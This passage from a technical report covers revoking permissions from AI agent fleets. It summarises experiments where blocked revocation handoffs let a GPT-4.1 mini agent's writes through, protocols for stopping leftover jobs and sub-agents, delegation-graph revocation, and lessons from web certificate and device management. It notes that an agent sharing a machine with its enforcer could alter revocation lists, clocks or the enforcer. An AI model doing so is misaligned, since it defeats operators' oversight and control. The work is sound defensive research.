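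The authority therefore needs either evidence from the gateways and the systems they protect, or an extra assumption. If it grants permission through a lease and assumes that the enforcers work correctly, it can stop renewing the lease and infer from its expiry that the permission has ended.

Receipts from every gateway are not enough either. A gateway might issue a receipt and still let calls through because of a bug, or an agent might reach the database by another route. C5 therefore requires observing the effects independently of the gateways.

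### An experiment with one blocked handoff

Liu and colleagues measured the gap between delivering a revocation and enforcing it, using 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways controlled access to a file store and a PostgreSQL database. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent signed revocation notices to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver passed them to four gateways. A firewall rule then blocked only the traffic from receiver B to the part of its gateways that accepts revocations. Receiver B still got every notice, stored it and reported success.

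Each trial replayed 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row. With every link working, the gateways refused all of them. With the handoff blocked, B's four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. This happened in all 30 trials and in 30 more on a separately built set of machines. Once the block was removed, the gateways refused every call. Liu and colleagues counted the effects directly in the file store and database, so the result does not depend on the gateways' own reports.

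The proportion, 112 of 225 (49.78%), follows from the layout of the test, because Liu and colleagues assigned half of the gateways, and 112 of the calls, to the receiver whose link they blocked. If they had cut off one gateway instead of four, the proportion would have been about 12.5%. The experiment shows that a revocation can fail at half of the gateways while every delivery report is positive, but it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

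The same thing happened when they replaced their own refusal code with Open Policy Agent. They ran two copies of the engine and blocked updates to one, and that copy then allowed all 112 of its calls.

They also tested a live agent, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on ten tasks from the MCPMark benchmark. Each task ran twice under each condition, and they revoked the agent's authority just after its first tool call. Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across the 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. With the handoff blocked, it made 344 more calls. The gateways allowed all of them, and 145 affected files or the database.

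The gap between 31 and 344 partly reflects the agent's behaviour, since an agent that is repeatedly refused tends to stop sooner. The agent also passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, but a revoked agent does not need to be good at its tasks to change a database.

To judge completion, Liu and colleagues built a monitor. The operator first registers the gateways, the calls to watch and the period of observation, none of which can change later. The monitor then gives one of four verdicts:

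- **Complete:** every gateway has sent a receipt, the period is over, and the records cover every registered call and contain no allowed call or effect.
- **Partial enforcement:** some receipts are missing.
- **Indeterminate:** the receipts are there, but the evidence about effects is not.
- **Violated:** a gateway allowed a call, or a forbidden effect occurred.

A receipt that arrives late does not undo a violation. Only one of eight test cases was a completed revocation. A rule that treated C3 as completion was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that treated C4 as completion was wrong in five. The monitor made no mistakes, though Liu and colleagues wrote the cases to test it.

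Storing 1,024 receipts took the monitor 3.8 seconds. At that rate, 2,000 would take over seven seconds, and the time per receipt grew with the number of gateways. Liu and colleagues expect a production version to need batching or a different database.

### Work that outlives a credential

Work that an agent started earlier may still take effect after every gateway has begun refusing new calls. Suppose that at 11:50 a record-keeping agent schedules a bulk update for 12:30 and hands part of the job to a sub-agent. Even if the operator cancels the agent's task at noon, revokes its credential and confirms that its process has exited, the update can still run at 12:30.

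Zhu and Wang list several things that can carry authority past the end of the agent that created them:

| What remains | Why cancelling the agent's credential may not stop it |
|---|---|
| Queued job | Another program runs it, often under its own credential |
| Reservation, such as a hold on funds | The service checked the credential when it made the reservation and may not check again |
| Scheduled trigger | It creates new jobs later, without the agent |
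| Sub-agent | It may have a separate credential |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor is terminated as a distinct risk, and recommends passing a stop signal down to them. This works for sub-agents that are running and reachable, but a queued job has no process to receive the signal.

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with all of these together. It starts from the root, the original grant from which the agent and everything it started derive their authority. Each root has an epoch number, as in He and Yu's broker.

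1. **Cut.** The authority raises the epoch number and from then on issues, extends and delegates nothing under the old one. It also freezes a list of the systems and messages it has to account for. Authority that it issued earlier still works.
2. **Fence.** Each service that can produce an effect starts refusing anything that depends on the old number. If the service accepted an action before its fence, the action stands and the service issues a receipt for it.
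3. **Certificate.** Each service signs a report of what it had accepted and what remains open. A verifier combines the reports and signs a certificate only if nothing is missing.

Messages between services make it harder to confirm that an agent has stopped, because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a job is travelling between them. Zhu and Wang give every message its own identifier, and the verifier matches each message sent with a record that it was accepted, refused or left to expire. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

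The verifier has three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the old authority can no longer lead to new effects through the registered systems. "Not quiescent" means that there is evidence that something is still live, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes the other two verdicts to "quiescent" without new evidence. A service with no way to query, block or expire old work can never contribute to a "quiescent" verdict, so an operator whose agents use many outside services should expect "indeterminate" often.

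Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on simulated services. In the most useful comparison, a separate process prepared an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The service accepted the action in both cases with cancellation alone and in the case with a cut but no fence. The fence is what stops a late action, since the service refused the same action in both cases with a cut and a fence, after a restart, and when a process with outdated information tried it.

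The other cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reopen a finished transfer. All 17 gave the expected outcome, and a separately written checker agreed with each one. The checker also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered. No real provider took part, so the test supports the protocol's logic but does not show that the protocol is practical. It is unclear how many existing services could produce the reports.

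### Which sub-agents lose authority

Stopping everything that a revoked agent started can go too far, because agents often share helpers. Suppose that the authority has authorised a scheduling agent (A) and a billing agent (B). Both delegate work to a records agent (C), which has its own helper (D):

```
             +--> A --+
authority ---|        |--> C --> D
             +--> B --+
```

If the authority withdraws only the delegation from A to C, the records agent is still entitled to work for B. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. Let G be the graph of delegations, R the set of withdrawn ones, and reach( ) the set of agents that one can get to from the authority by following the arrows. The agents that lose their authority are

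reach(G) \ reach(G \ R),

which are those with a path from the authority before the withdrawal and none after it. In the example, this gives:

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents still reachable | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, B, C, D | None |
| B to C | A, B, C, D | None |
| A to C and B to C | A, B | C, D |
| Authority to A | B, C, D | A |
| C to D | A, B, C | D |

A simpler system would revoke C and everything below it as soon as A withdrew its delegation, interrupting the work for B. A system that searches only within one organisation can revoke too little. If A were C's only source of authority and another company ran D, the search would stop at C and leave D active.

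The table's third row matters in an emergency. Withdrawing either delegation alone removes nobody's authority, so software that works out each withdrawal separately and adds up the results would revoke no one. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated groups of withdrawals. The authority has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph, then search it once.

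Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed delegations recorded from 500 runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid delegation. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, whereas revoking the whole branch always removed it. In all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost authority, the search within one organisation missed at least one agent. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these figures do not show how common shared agents are.

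Finding the affected agents in a graph of 2,000 took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. An enforcer runs both steps when a revocation arrives, not on every call. The evidence includes each agent's signed list of the delegations it has accepted, so no one can make an agent appear cut off by hiding a surviving delegation.

The rule assumes that an agent needs only one delegation. If C needs approval from both A and B, losing either approval should stop C, so the operator needs a different rule. The operator should also draw a separate graph for each permission. If A lets C write to the database and B only lets it read, withdrawing A's delegation should end C's right to write.

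C also may not finish A's jobs just because it still works for B. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, C can continue one of those jobs only after a new decision authorises that specific job under B's authority.

### Standards for sending revocation events

An authority often has to tell other companies' services about a revocation. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, announced the approval of two relevant specifications.

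*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how one system can send security events to another over a continuing stream. The receiving system can poll for events or have them pushed to it, and it can request events about particular subjects. These subjects may be "human or robotic principals", so they can include AI agents.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events themselves. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include these four among eight types:

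| Event | Possible use for an agent |
|---|---|
| Session revoked | End the agent's login at an outside service |
| Credential change | Report that the authority has cancelled the agent's certificate |
| Token claims change | Report that the agent's role no longer includes writing |
| Risk level change | Report that the agent's risk has risen from low to high |

None of the eight covers withdrawing one agent's delegation to another or cancelling a task. For their Keycloak experiment, Liu, Yu and Zhang had to write their own software to translate a "session revoked" event into the end of a delegation.

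These standards also do not confirm enforcement. Under *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, the recipient checks the event, stores it and should reply at once, before doing anything else with it. A success reply therefore corresponds to C3 at most, and receiver B in the blocked-handoff experiment was following the standard when it reported success. After that reply, the recipient must not count on getting the event again. Polling does not help, because Keycloak no longer had the event waiting once a push had succeeded.

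Backman and colleagues add that events "are not commands", and recipients may ignore events that do not interest them. The Shared Signals Framework likewise lets each deployment decide whether an event is informational or requires enforcement. An operator that relies on an outside service should therefore agree in advance on what the service will do when it receives a "session revoked" event, how quickly, and how it will confirm that it has done so.

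The framework helps detect a broken stream, though its checks cover only delivery. Revocations are rare, so a long silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. Either side can check with a verification event, and a sender must notify the recipient before pausing a stream.

Products may also differ in how they use CAEP. The group responsible for the CAEP interoperability profile agreed in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

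### The noon revocation, step by step

The example authority could combine these methods as follows.

**Block new grants.** At noon, the authority stops issuing and renewing every lease, budget, credential and delegation that allows writes to the production database. It lists what it must account for: the 2,000 decision points, any sub-agents that lose authority under VERA's rule, and every queue or scheduler that might contain a database job. It also records the current position in the database's log.

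**Notify.** The authority publishes version 42 and pushes a notice to every decision point. It cancels running tasks and queued jobs, and sends events to outside services where agents have open sessions. Meanwhile, the database's owner removes write permission from the agents' accounts. Removing this permission is a fence in Zhu and Wang's sense, and it stops late writes from all 2,000 agents at once. In an emergency, the owner should do this first. The other measures are still necessary because a queued job may run under a different account. The owner also has to check whether other software shares the agents' accounts, since that software would lose write access too.

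Each decision point sends an enforcement receipt once it is applying version 42. The receipt contains the decision point's identity, the policy version and the time. A success message from the distributor or a device-management tool does not count as a receipt. Suppose 1,999 receipts have arrived by 12:01.

The authority checks for continued effects by reading the database's own log for agent writes after noon. If there are none, it may be because no agent tried to write, so the authority also sends a harmless test write to a dummy record through each enforcer. The enforcer itself must refuse the write, because a refusal by the database would not show that version 42 is in force. The observation period must be long enough to include scheduled work, such as the bulk update due at 12:30.

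If a decision point sends no receipt, the authority treats the revocation as incomplete and tries another route, such as a direct request or a second distributor. Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated 1,000 gateways with 20% of them cut off from the normal path. Push with an independent repair path let through 0.9 stale calls per gateway, compared with 51 for polling a log, but used about eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half of the gateways cut off, repair still kept stale calls low, but it used 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that they had set in advance.

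If no route works, the operator can block the machine's connection to the database or shut the machine down. Blocking the connection is usually better, because the agents can continue with work that is still allowed.

The decision point that has not responded is on the machine that lost its link at 11:58. Its agents have saved only drafts since noon, so the revocation has probably already taken effect there, but the authority cannot confirm this until the link returns at 12:20 and the receipt arrives. The revocation latency may therefore be about a minute, even though confirmation takes twenty minutes.

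The database's log could still show that the receipt is wrong. If the log contains a write from that machine at 12:05, the revocation failed, regardless of what the decision point reported afterwards. An administrator then has to restore the affected rows and find out how the write got through.

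## Lessons from certificate revocation

Web browsers face the same problem as the machine that lost its link. A browser checks a website's certificate locally, but the company that issued the certificate may have since revoked it. Engineers have spent more than 25 years trying to inform browsers of revocations, and researchers have measured how well those efforts worked.

### What a web certificate proves

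A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

When a browser connects, the website sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching secret key. The browser checks the issuer's signature, following a chain of certificates up to a root certificate that came with the browser or the operating system. It also checks that the certificate has not expired. It can do this without contacting the issuer, just as a decision point can apply version 41 without contacting the authority.

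Someone who steals a website's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but it cannot alter the copies already in circulation, which still pass every check. The browser therefore needs another source of information about revocations.

### Revocation lists and live queries

The oldest source of revocation data is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial number of every unexpired certificate that the issuer has revoked. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, with 1,562 entries. The list is valid for nine days, so a browser that saves it on the first day could accept a certificate revoked an hour later until the list expires.

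The size of revocation lists was a bigger problem than their age. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Liu, Tome and colleagues downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months. Half of the lists were under 900 bytes, but most certificates depended on the larger ones, so the median certificate's list was 51 kB. The largest list was 76 MB. To check one certificate, a browser had to download that certificate's entire list before it could finish connecting.

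The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the list with a query about a single certificate. The issuer returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in less than 1 kB. But every new connection then had to wait for the issuer. The median wait in Firefox was 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The answer could also be old, because issuers prepare answers in advance and browsers save them. One answer in APNIC's article was valid for seven days.

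OCSP also gave issuers a record of people's browsing, because each query identified the certificate of the site that someone at a particular IP address was about to visit. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year.

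Most browsers accepted a certificate if the issuer did not answer their OCSP query about whether it had been revoked, so that an issuer's outage would not make its customers' websites unreachable. An attacker on the same wireless network as the victim could therefore disable the check by blocking the query. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, called online checking useless "because it doesn't stop attacks", and Chrome dropped routine OCSP queries in 2012.

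Stapling moves the query from the browser to the website. The website regularly fetches a signed OCSP answer about its own certificate and attaches it to each connection. The browser doesn't wait, the issuer doesn't find out who is visiting, and one answer serves thousands of visitors. But every website's administrator has to turn stapling on. In March 2015, only about 3% of certificates had stapling support on every server that used them. An attacker with a stolen key can also leave out the answer, and the browser will treat the site as one that doesn't use stapling. To prevent this, the issuer can put a "must-staple" marker in the certificate, which tells the browser to require a stapled answer.

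### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read secret keys from a web server's memory. The administrator of each affected website had to replace its key and certificate and ask the issuer to revoke the old certificate.

Liu, Tome and colleagues used 74 scans of the internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015, to follow about 5 million valid certificates. Before Heartbleed, issuers had revoked just over 1% of unexpired certificates. By the end of the scans, mostly because of Heartbleed, they had revoked over 8%, which was still far too few. Earlier research that the paper cites found that a month after the disclosure, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Owners soon returned to their earlier revocation habits, although many vulnerable certificates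 remained in use.

Browsers often accepted a certificate even when it had been revoked promptly. The researchers built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate in the chain and refused to connect when it couldn't get a revocation status. Internet Explorer did best. None of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation, and those on Android accepted a certificate even when the website had stapled a "revoked" status to it.

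Administrators argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked for revocations, and browser makers argued that checking was pointless because administrators rarely revoked certificates.

### Lists from the browser maker

Google instead collected revocations itself and sent them to Chrome in advance, in a file called a CRLSet. Chrome could then check a certificate without delay or loss of privacy. To keep the file below 250 kB, Google left out most revocations. Liu, Tome and colleagues found only 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in the file, or 0.35%. Even for the 1,000 most popular domains, the file had contained only 41 of 392.

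The revocations that the file did include appeared fairly quickly, 60% within a day and more than 90% within two. But Google also removed some entries a median of 187 days before the certificates expired, and Chrome would then have accepted those certificates again.

Mozilla found that recent CRLSets included about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, still only about 1%. Google selects entries partly by the reason given for the revocation, and Mozilla objects that these reasons are unreliable. About half of all revocations give no reason, and some of those probably involve security problems that the certificate's owner preferred not to disclose.

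Mozilla's system, CRLite, includes every revoked certificate that appears in the public transparency logs. It stores them in a filter, a compact table that flags every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. A second filter corrects these errors. Mozilla can prepare both filters in advance because the logs also contain the valid certificates.

The issuers' revocation lists total about 300 MB. CRLite replaces them with an average download of 300 kB a day, made up of a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla later extended the rollout to Android, so the 2015 finding that no mobile browser checks revocations is out of date.

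CRLite solves the problems of size, privacy and coverage, but Firefox updates its copy of the revocation data only every 12 hours. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds can make 21,600 calls in that time.

Software other than browsers has fewer ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. In *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*, Alden (2025) notes that programs on Linux have no standard way to share revocation lists, which became a problem once Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service. Many agents run on Linux and connect to their tools through ordinary software libraries, so an operator should test whether its agents would reject a tool server with a revoked certificate.

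*Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) proposes RevDNS, which would publish revocations through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Browsers already query this directory before they connect, so the check would add no delay. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users and save the results, would answer 99.8% of checks without contacting the issuer. The records for 612 million Let's Encrypt certificates would fit in 345 MB.

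RevDNS would also reduce dependence on a few large content delivery companies such as Akamai, which serves 62% of all revocation responses. The paper describes RevDNS's guarantees as "real-time", but a saved answer can be as old as the resolver's settings allow. The system is efficient because 99.8% of its answers are saved ones, which the issuer has not just confirmed.

### Letting certificates expire

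In 2011, Langley proposed the simpler solution of making certificates valid for only a few days. "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it," he wrote. A website could keep the same key and download a fresh certificate automatically, and browsers would only need to check the date.

Let's Encrypt made short-lived certificates generally available in January 2026. They last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026). Website owners have to request them, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. Under industry rules summarised by Entrust (2023), an issuer does not have to revoke a certificate that lasts seven days or less, or publish its status, because the certificate would expire before many cached revocation lists and status responses do.

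The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are getting shorter too. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* gives the limits as 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, dated July 2026, still lists a default of 90 days, which is due to fall to 45 by February 2028.

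The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation fails if any of several parties does nothing. The owner has to report the problem, the issuer has to act on it, and the browser has to obtain the result. Expiry depends only on the browser's clock, and the ballot calls it "incredibly reliable" by comparison. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, five abstained and none opposed it. All four browser makers that voted supported it.

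HARICA, a Greek issuer, eventually voted for the ballot, but it had objected during the debate in *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025). It expected to issue eight times as many certificates, with customers bearing part of the cost, and it doubted that the transparency logs could handle the volume. It also argued that few domains change owners in a given year, so the rule would burden everyone to deal with a few cases.

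APNIC criticises the change because attackers now work in minutes or hours, so a stolen key is about as useful to them with a 45-day certificate as with a 90-day one. This is a good reason to think 47 days is still too long, but not a good reason to keep the limit at 398 days, because a shorter limit still helps with problems that can go unnoticed for months, such as a domain changing owners.

### DigiCert's mass revocation

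In July 2024, the issuer DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 certificates because of a missing underscore. A customer could prove control of a domain by adding a random code from DigiCert to the domain's public records. In one version of this method, the code had to begin with an underscore so that it could never match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) found that it had left out the underscore in about 0.4% of these validations. The chance of a match was practically zero, but industry rules required revocation within 24 hours.

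The technical work was easy. At the average of 38 bytes an entry that Liu, Tome and colleagues measured, the revocations would add about 3 MB to DigiCert's lists. The incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), describes what happened instead:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke the certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It hears that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to stop it |
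| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary restraining order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for all customers to 3 August |
| 1 August | Requests for special treatment overwhelm the staff reviewing them |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has revoked all 83,267 |

DigiCert had the right to revoke under its agreement with Alegeus, but this did not prevent the order. The order protected only one of the 6,807 customers ADGM counted, and the others probably did more to cause the delay. Some of them operated critical infrastructure and could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. Many never saw the warning, and some mistook the email for phishing. Most replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems could not finish within a day.

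DigiCert had planned to refuse all extensions, so it had no record of which customers might deserve one. When it changed its mind, the same staff had to judge thousands of requests and help customers replace their certificates. DigiCert asked Google's Chrome team for its view, and the team replied that it had no power to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks.

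One commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and notified customers afterwards. DigiCert would then have met the deadline, but it would have cut off critical services to remove a negligible risk. Revoking first makes more sense for the noon withdrawal, where each further write could cause damage.

An organisation that runs agents can expect similar pressure. If the authority withdraws write permission from 500 of the example agents while they are preparing records for that afternoon's payroll, the payroll department will immediately ask for a delay. The authority should decide beforehand which tasks can justify a delay, who may approve it and how people would do the work without the agents.

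Short leases also end by default, so whoever wants more time has to justify a renewal. DigiCert's certificates, by contrast, worked until the company revoked them, and its customers could oppose the revocation. A court could order a lease renewed too, but it would have to do so before the lease expired to prevent an interruption.

### What carries over to agents

The delays that are acceptable on the web are far too long for agents. This table shows how many calls one example agent could make if its authority lapsed as slowly as a web certificate's:

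| Method | Longest use after revocation | Calls by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 47-day certificate with no revocation check | 47 days | 2.03 million |
| Revocation list, as in APNIC's example | 9 days | 389,000 |
| OCSP answer, stapled or not, as in APNIC's example | 7 days | 302,000 |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived certificate | 160 hours | 288,000 |
| CRLite | 12 hours, plus the time to prepare the update | At least 21,600 |
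| 40-second lease | 40 seconds | 20 |

Certificate issuers could not renew the whole web's certificates every 40 seconds, but the example authority can renew its whole fleet that often by handling 50 renewals a second. It doesn't have to verify control of a domain or add an entry to a public log for each renewal, so HARICA's objections mostly do not apply.

The authority must be much more reliable than a certificate issuer. Let's Encrypt issued no certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026, according to Encryption Consulting. That interruption would hardly affect a website with a six-day certificate, provided the site renews a day or two early. With 40-second leases, the same interruption would stop the fleet within a minute and block about 9 million calls.

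A fleet does not have the size problem that led from revocation lists to OCSP and then to CRLite. If the authority revoked the credentials of all 2,000 agents, the list would be about 76 kB. Every decision point could download the full list once a minute, for a total of about 2.5 MB a second, so the authority can always include every revocation. It should keep each entry until the credential would have expired, because removing an entry early would in effect restore the permission.

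Privacy is also less of an obstacle. An organisation normally wants a record of which tools its agents use, so a central status service gives it no information it should not have. But if another company runs the service, that company could follow the organisation's work.

Stapling suits agents well if the enforcer requires it, as services do with Deochake's heartbeats. Almost no websites stapled, so browsers had to accept those that didn't. An organisation can require stapling everywhere from the first day, at least for services it controls.

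An organisation's greatest advantage over a certificate issuer is that it can have a complete list of its enforcers. An issuer has no way to find out which browsers have received a revocation, and Liu, Tome and colleagues had to build test websites to learn which browsers checked for revocations at all. The example authority can use its enforcement receipts to find out which enforcers have received a revocation. It can also revoke a stolen credential without waiting for the team that runs the agent, whereas most of the response to Heartbleed failed because it relied on website operators to act.

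### Where the comparison fails

A certificate proves identity, and revoking it ends all trust in it. The noon withdrawal removes one permission, and the agents keep their identities and most of their other work. If the authority could only revoke identities, it would have to stop the record-keeping agents completely or issue them new credentials with fewer rights.

An old certificate is also harmless most of the time. As HARICA pointed out, a domain's former owner can misuse one only by redirecting or intercepting visitors' traffic, which takes skill and access to the right part of the network. An agent, however, may use a withdrawn permission on its next call, within two seconds, without any attacker. The web's long tolerance of failed revocations is therefore weak evidence that a fleet could tolerate them.

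Another difference is that a browser runs on a separate computer from the website it checks, while an agent often runs on the same machine as its enforcer. An agent that can execute code there might alter the saved revocation list, change the clock or stop the enforcer, so the operator has to block its access to all three.

Finally, a revoked agent may leave behind scheduled jobs and sub-agents that need to be cleaned up, whereas a browser that rejects a certificate does not open the connection and leaves nothing to clean up.

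## Lessons from mobile device management

Employers manage phones and laptops with tools known as mobile device management (MDM). Unlike a certificate issuer, an employer has a list of the devices, and each one runs software that applies the employer's rules. But phones can be lost, stolen or left in a drawer, so the employer also has to protect company data from devices it cannot contact.

### From enrolment to enforcement

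Management starts with enrolment, which places a device under the employer's policy. The device receives a certificate that identifies it to the management server. It then receives the employer's rules as profiles, which are files of settings such as a minimum passcode length or a list of blocked apps. Profiles can also configure coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

Suppose an employer changes the passcode rule for its iPhones. Under Apple's original protocol, each phone goes through these steps:

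1. The server sends a push message through Apple's notification service. According to Oracle's *iOS Mobile Device Management (MDM) Architecture*, the message contains no command and only signals that one is waiting.
2. The phone connects to the server and reports that it is idle. This is a check-in.
3. The server replies with a command to install the new profile.
4. The phone installs it and sends an acknowledgement.
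5. The server sends the next command, or an empty reply if there are none.

From then on, the phone's operating system enforces the rule, with or without a connection. How much it can enforce depends on the rule and the device. Microsoft notes in the documentation for Intune, its device-management service, that an iPhone makes its user set a PIN, but Android phones do not force users to turn on encryption. If a user breaks a rule that the phone does not enforce, Intune marks the phone as noncompliant, and the company's services can then block its access.

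### Devices that hold the rules themselves

Apple called its existing protocol "imperative and reactive" in a 2021 talk, *Meet declarative device management*. The server had to issue each command and poll for the result, and every change took several round trips. Under the replacement, declarative management, the server sends the device a set of rules and the conditions under which they apply, and the device applies them without further commands.

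The rules come in four kinds of declaration, each with a rough equivalent in the example fleet:

| Declaration | What it contains | Equivalent in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A rule or setting, such as a passcode length | The 100-row limit |
| Asset | Data that configurations refer to, such as a user's credential | The list of production databases |
| Activation | A set of configurations and, optionally, a condition for applying them | "If the agent keeps records, apply the database rules" |
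| Management | Details of the organisation and what its server supports | The authority's identity |

To update, the device downloads a list with the identifier and revision of every declaration, compares it with its own copies and fetches only what has changed. It applies each activation as a unit, so one invalid configuration blocks all the configurations in that activation. Then it sends a status report. The server can subscribe to particular facts, such as the operating system version, and the device sends a new report whenever one of them changes.

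Because the device stores the conditions, it can respond to changes in its own state while offline. Apple also suggests loading declarations in advance and activating them later by sending a single property. The example authority could use this for emergencies. Every decision point would already have a tested rule against writing to the production database, and at noon the authority would only need to send the flag that turns it on. This still depends on the flag arriving, whereas the permissions described earlier shrink as the policy ages without any message.

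Declarative management started as an addition to the old protocol, but Apple (2026) now presents it as "the new standard". Iru (2026), which sells device-management software, reports that version 27 of Apple's operating systems removes the older commands for managing software updates.

Apple says the design gives organisations more confidence that devices are in the desired state, even without an internet connection. However, a disconnected device can only maintain the last state it received, and some rules take effect only after the user acts. For example, a new passcode rule has no effect until the user chooses a new passcode, so the device reports separately on whether it has applied each declaration.

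### How long a change takes

Microsoft says Intune's push messages can take from no time to a few hours to reach an online device. If a message fails, the device should still get the change at its next routine check-in; these happen about every eight hours. New devices check in more often. Windows and Android devices check in every 3 minutes for the first 15 minutes, then every 15 minutes for two hours, while iPhones and Macs check in every 15 minutes for the first hour.

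Cabello Serrano (2026), in *Speed where it matters*, argues that the eight-hour figure is misleading because Intune completes 90% of policy updates, app installations and device actions in under an hour. In the example fleet, the other 10% would be 200 agents. Some administrators who replied to the post were more bothered by the lack of information than by the delay, and one said they would happily wait eight hours if Intune showed the reason.

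Removing a rule can be harder than adding one. When an administrator deletes a profile, Android devices and some parts of Windows keep most of its settings. A policy bundle avoids this problem if each version completely replaces the previous one.

### Wiping a device that is offline

If an employee loses a laptop, an administrator can send a remote wipe command to erase it and restore its factory settings. But a laptop that is switched off cannot receive the command. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune* explains that the wipe stays pending until the laptop checks in or its management certificate expires. The certificate lasts a year. A remote lock also depends on a check-in, so a thief who keeps the laptop off the network can avoid both.

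A pending wipe can also be a hazard to the employer. In Microsoft's online forum, an administrator asked for a way to cancel accidental wipes of devices that were still offline. A respondent called this a great request and pointed to a feature that requires a second administrator to approve each wipe, which can prevent a mistake only before someone sends the command.

A gentler command, "retire", removes company data and ends management of the device. It does not revoke access tokens that apps have already obtained, so a user may still be able to open Office apps afterwards. Microsoft therefore recommends controlling access at the services themselves.

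### Requiring recent proof of compliance

Microsoft calls this control conditional access, and it works without sending anything to the device. The device checks itself against the employer's rules and reports the result to Intune. Intune passes the result to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which issues the tokens that apps need to open email or company files. If the employer requires compliance, Entra issues tokens only to compliant devices.

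Intune treats a device as noncompliant if it hasn't reported within a set period. A stolen laptop that checks in receives the pending wipe, and one that the thief keeps from connecting to Intune loses access to email and files when the period ends. This is the idea most worth copying for agents, because a device that stops reporting loses access without anyone having to find it.

Microsoft Intune's default compliance settings are too loose for agents. A device can go 30 days without reporting its compliance status before Intune treats it as noncompliant, and administrators can set this period to anything from 1 to 120 days. Intune also treats a device with no assigned compliance policy as compliant. Microsoft advises customers who use conditional access to reverse that default, because otherwise a device that administrators have overlooked can pass the access check.

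A separate setting covers devices that report a problem. By default, Intune marks them noncompliant immediately, but Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune* describes how to give users a grace period to fix the problem.

### Ending access between checks

Entra checks compliance when it issues a token. Services normally accept the token until it expires, so a device that loses its compliant status can still read email until then. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, for example, access could continue for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account (Wong, 2025).

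Continuous access evaluation (CAE) shortens this delay. It is based on CAEP, the standard for security events. Services such as Exchange, which handles email, subscribe to events from Entra. When an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies Exchange, and Exchange stops accepting that user's tokens even though they have not expired. Exchange can also notify Entra of changes, such as when a user moves to a different network. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists near real time as the goal for critical events, with possible delays of up to 15 minutes. Network location rules take effect instantly.

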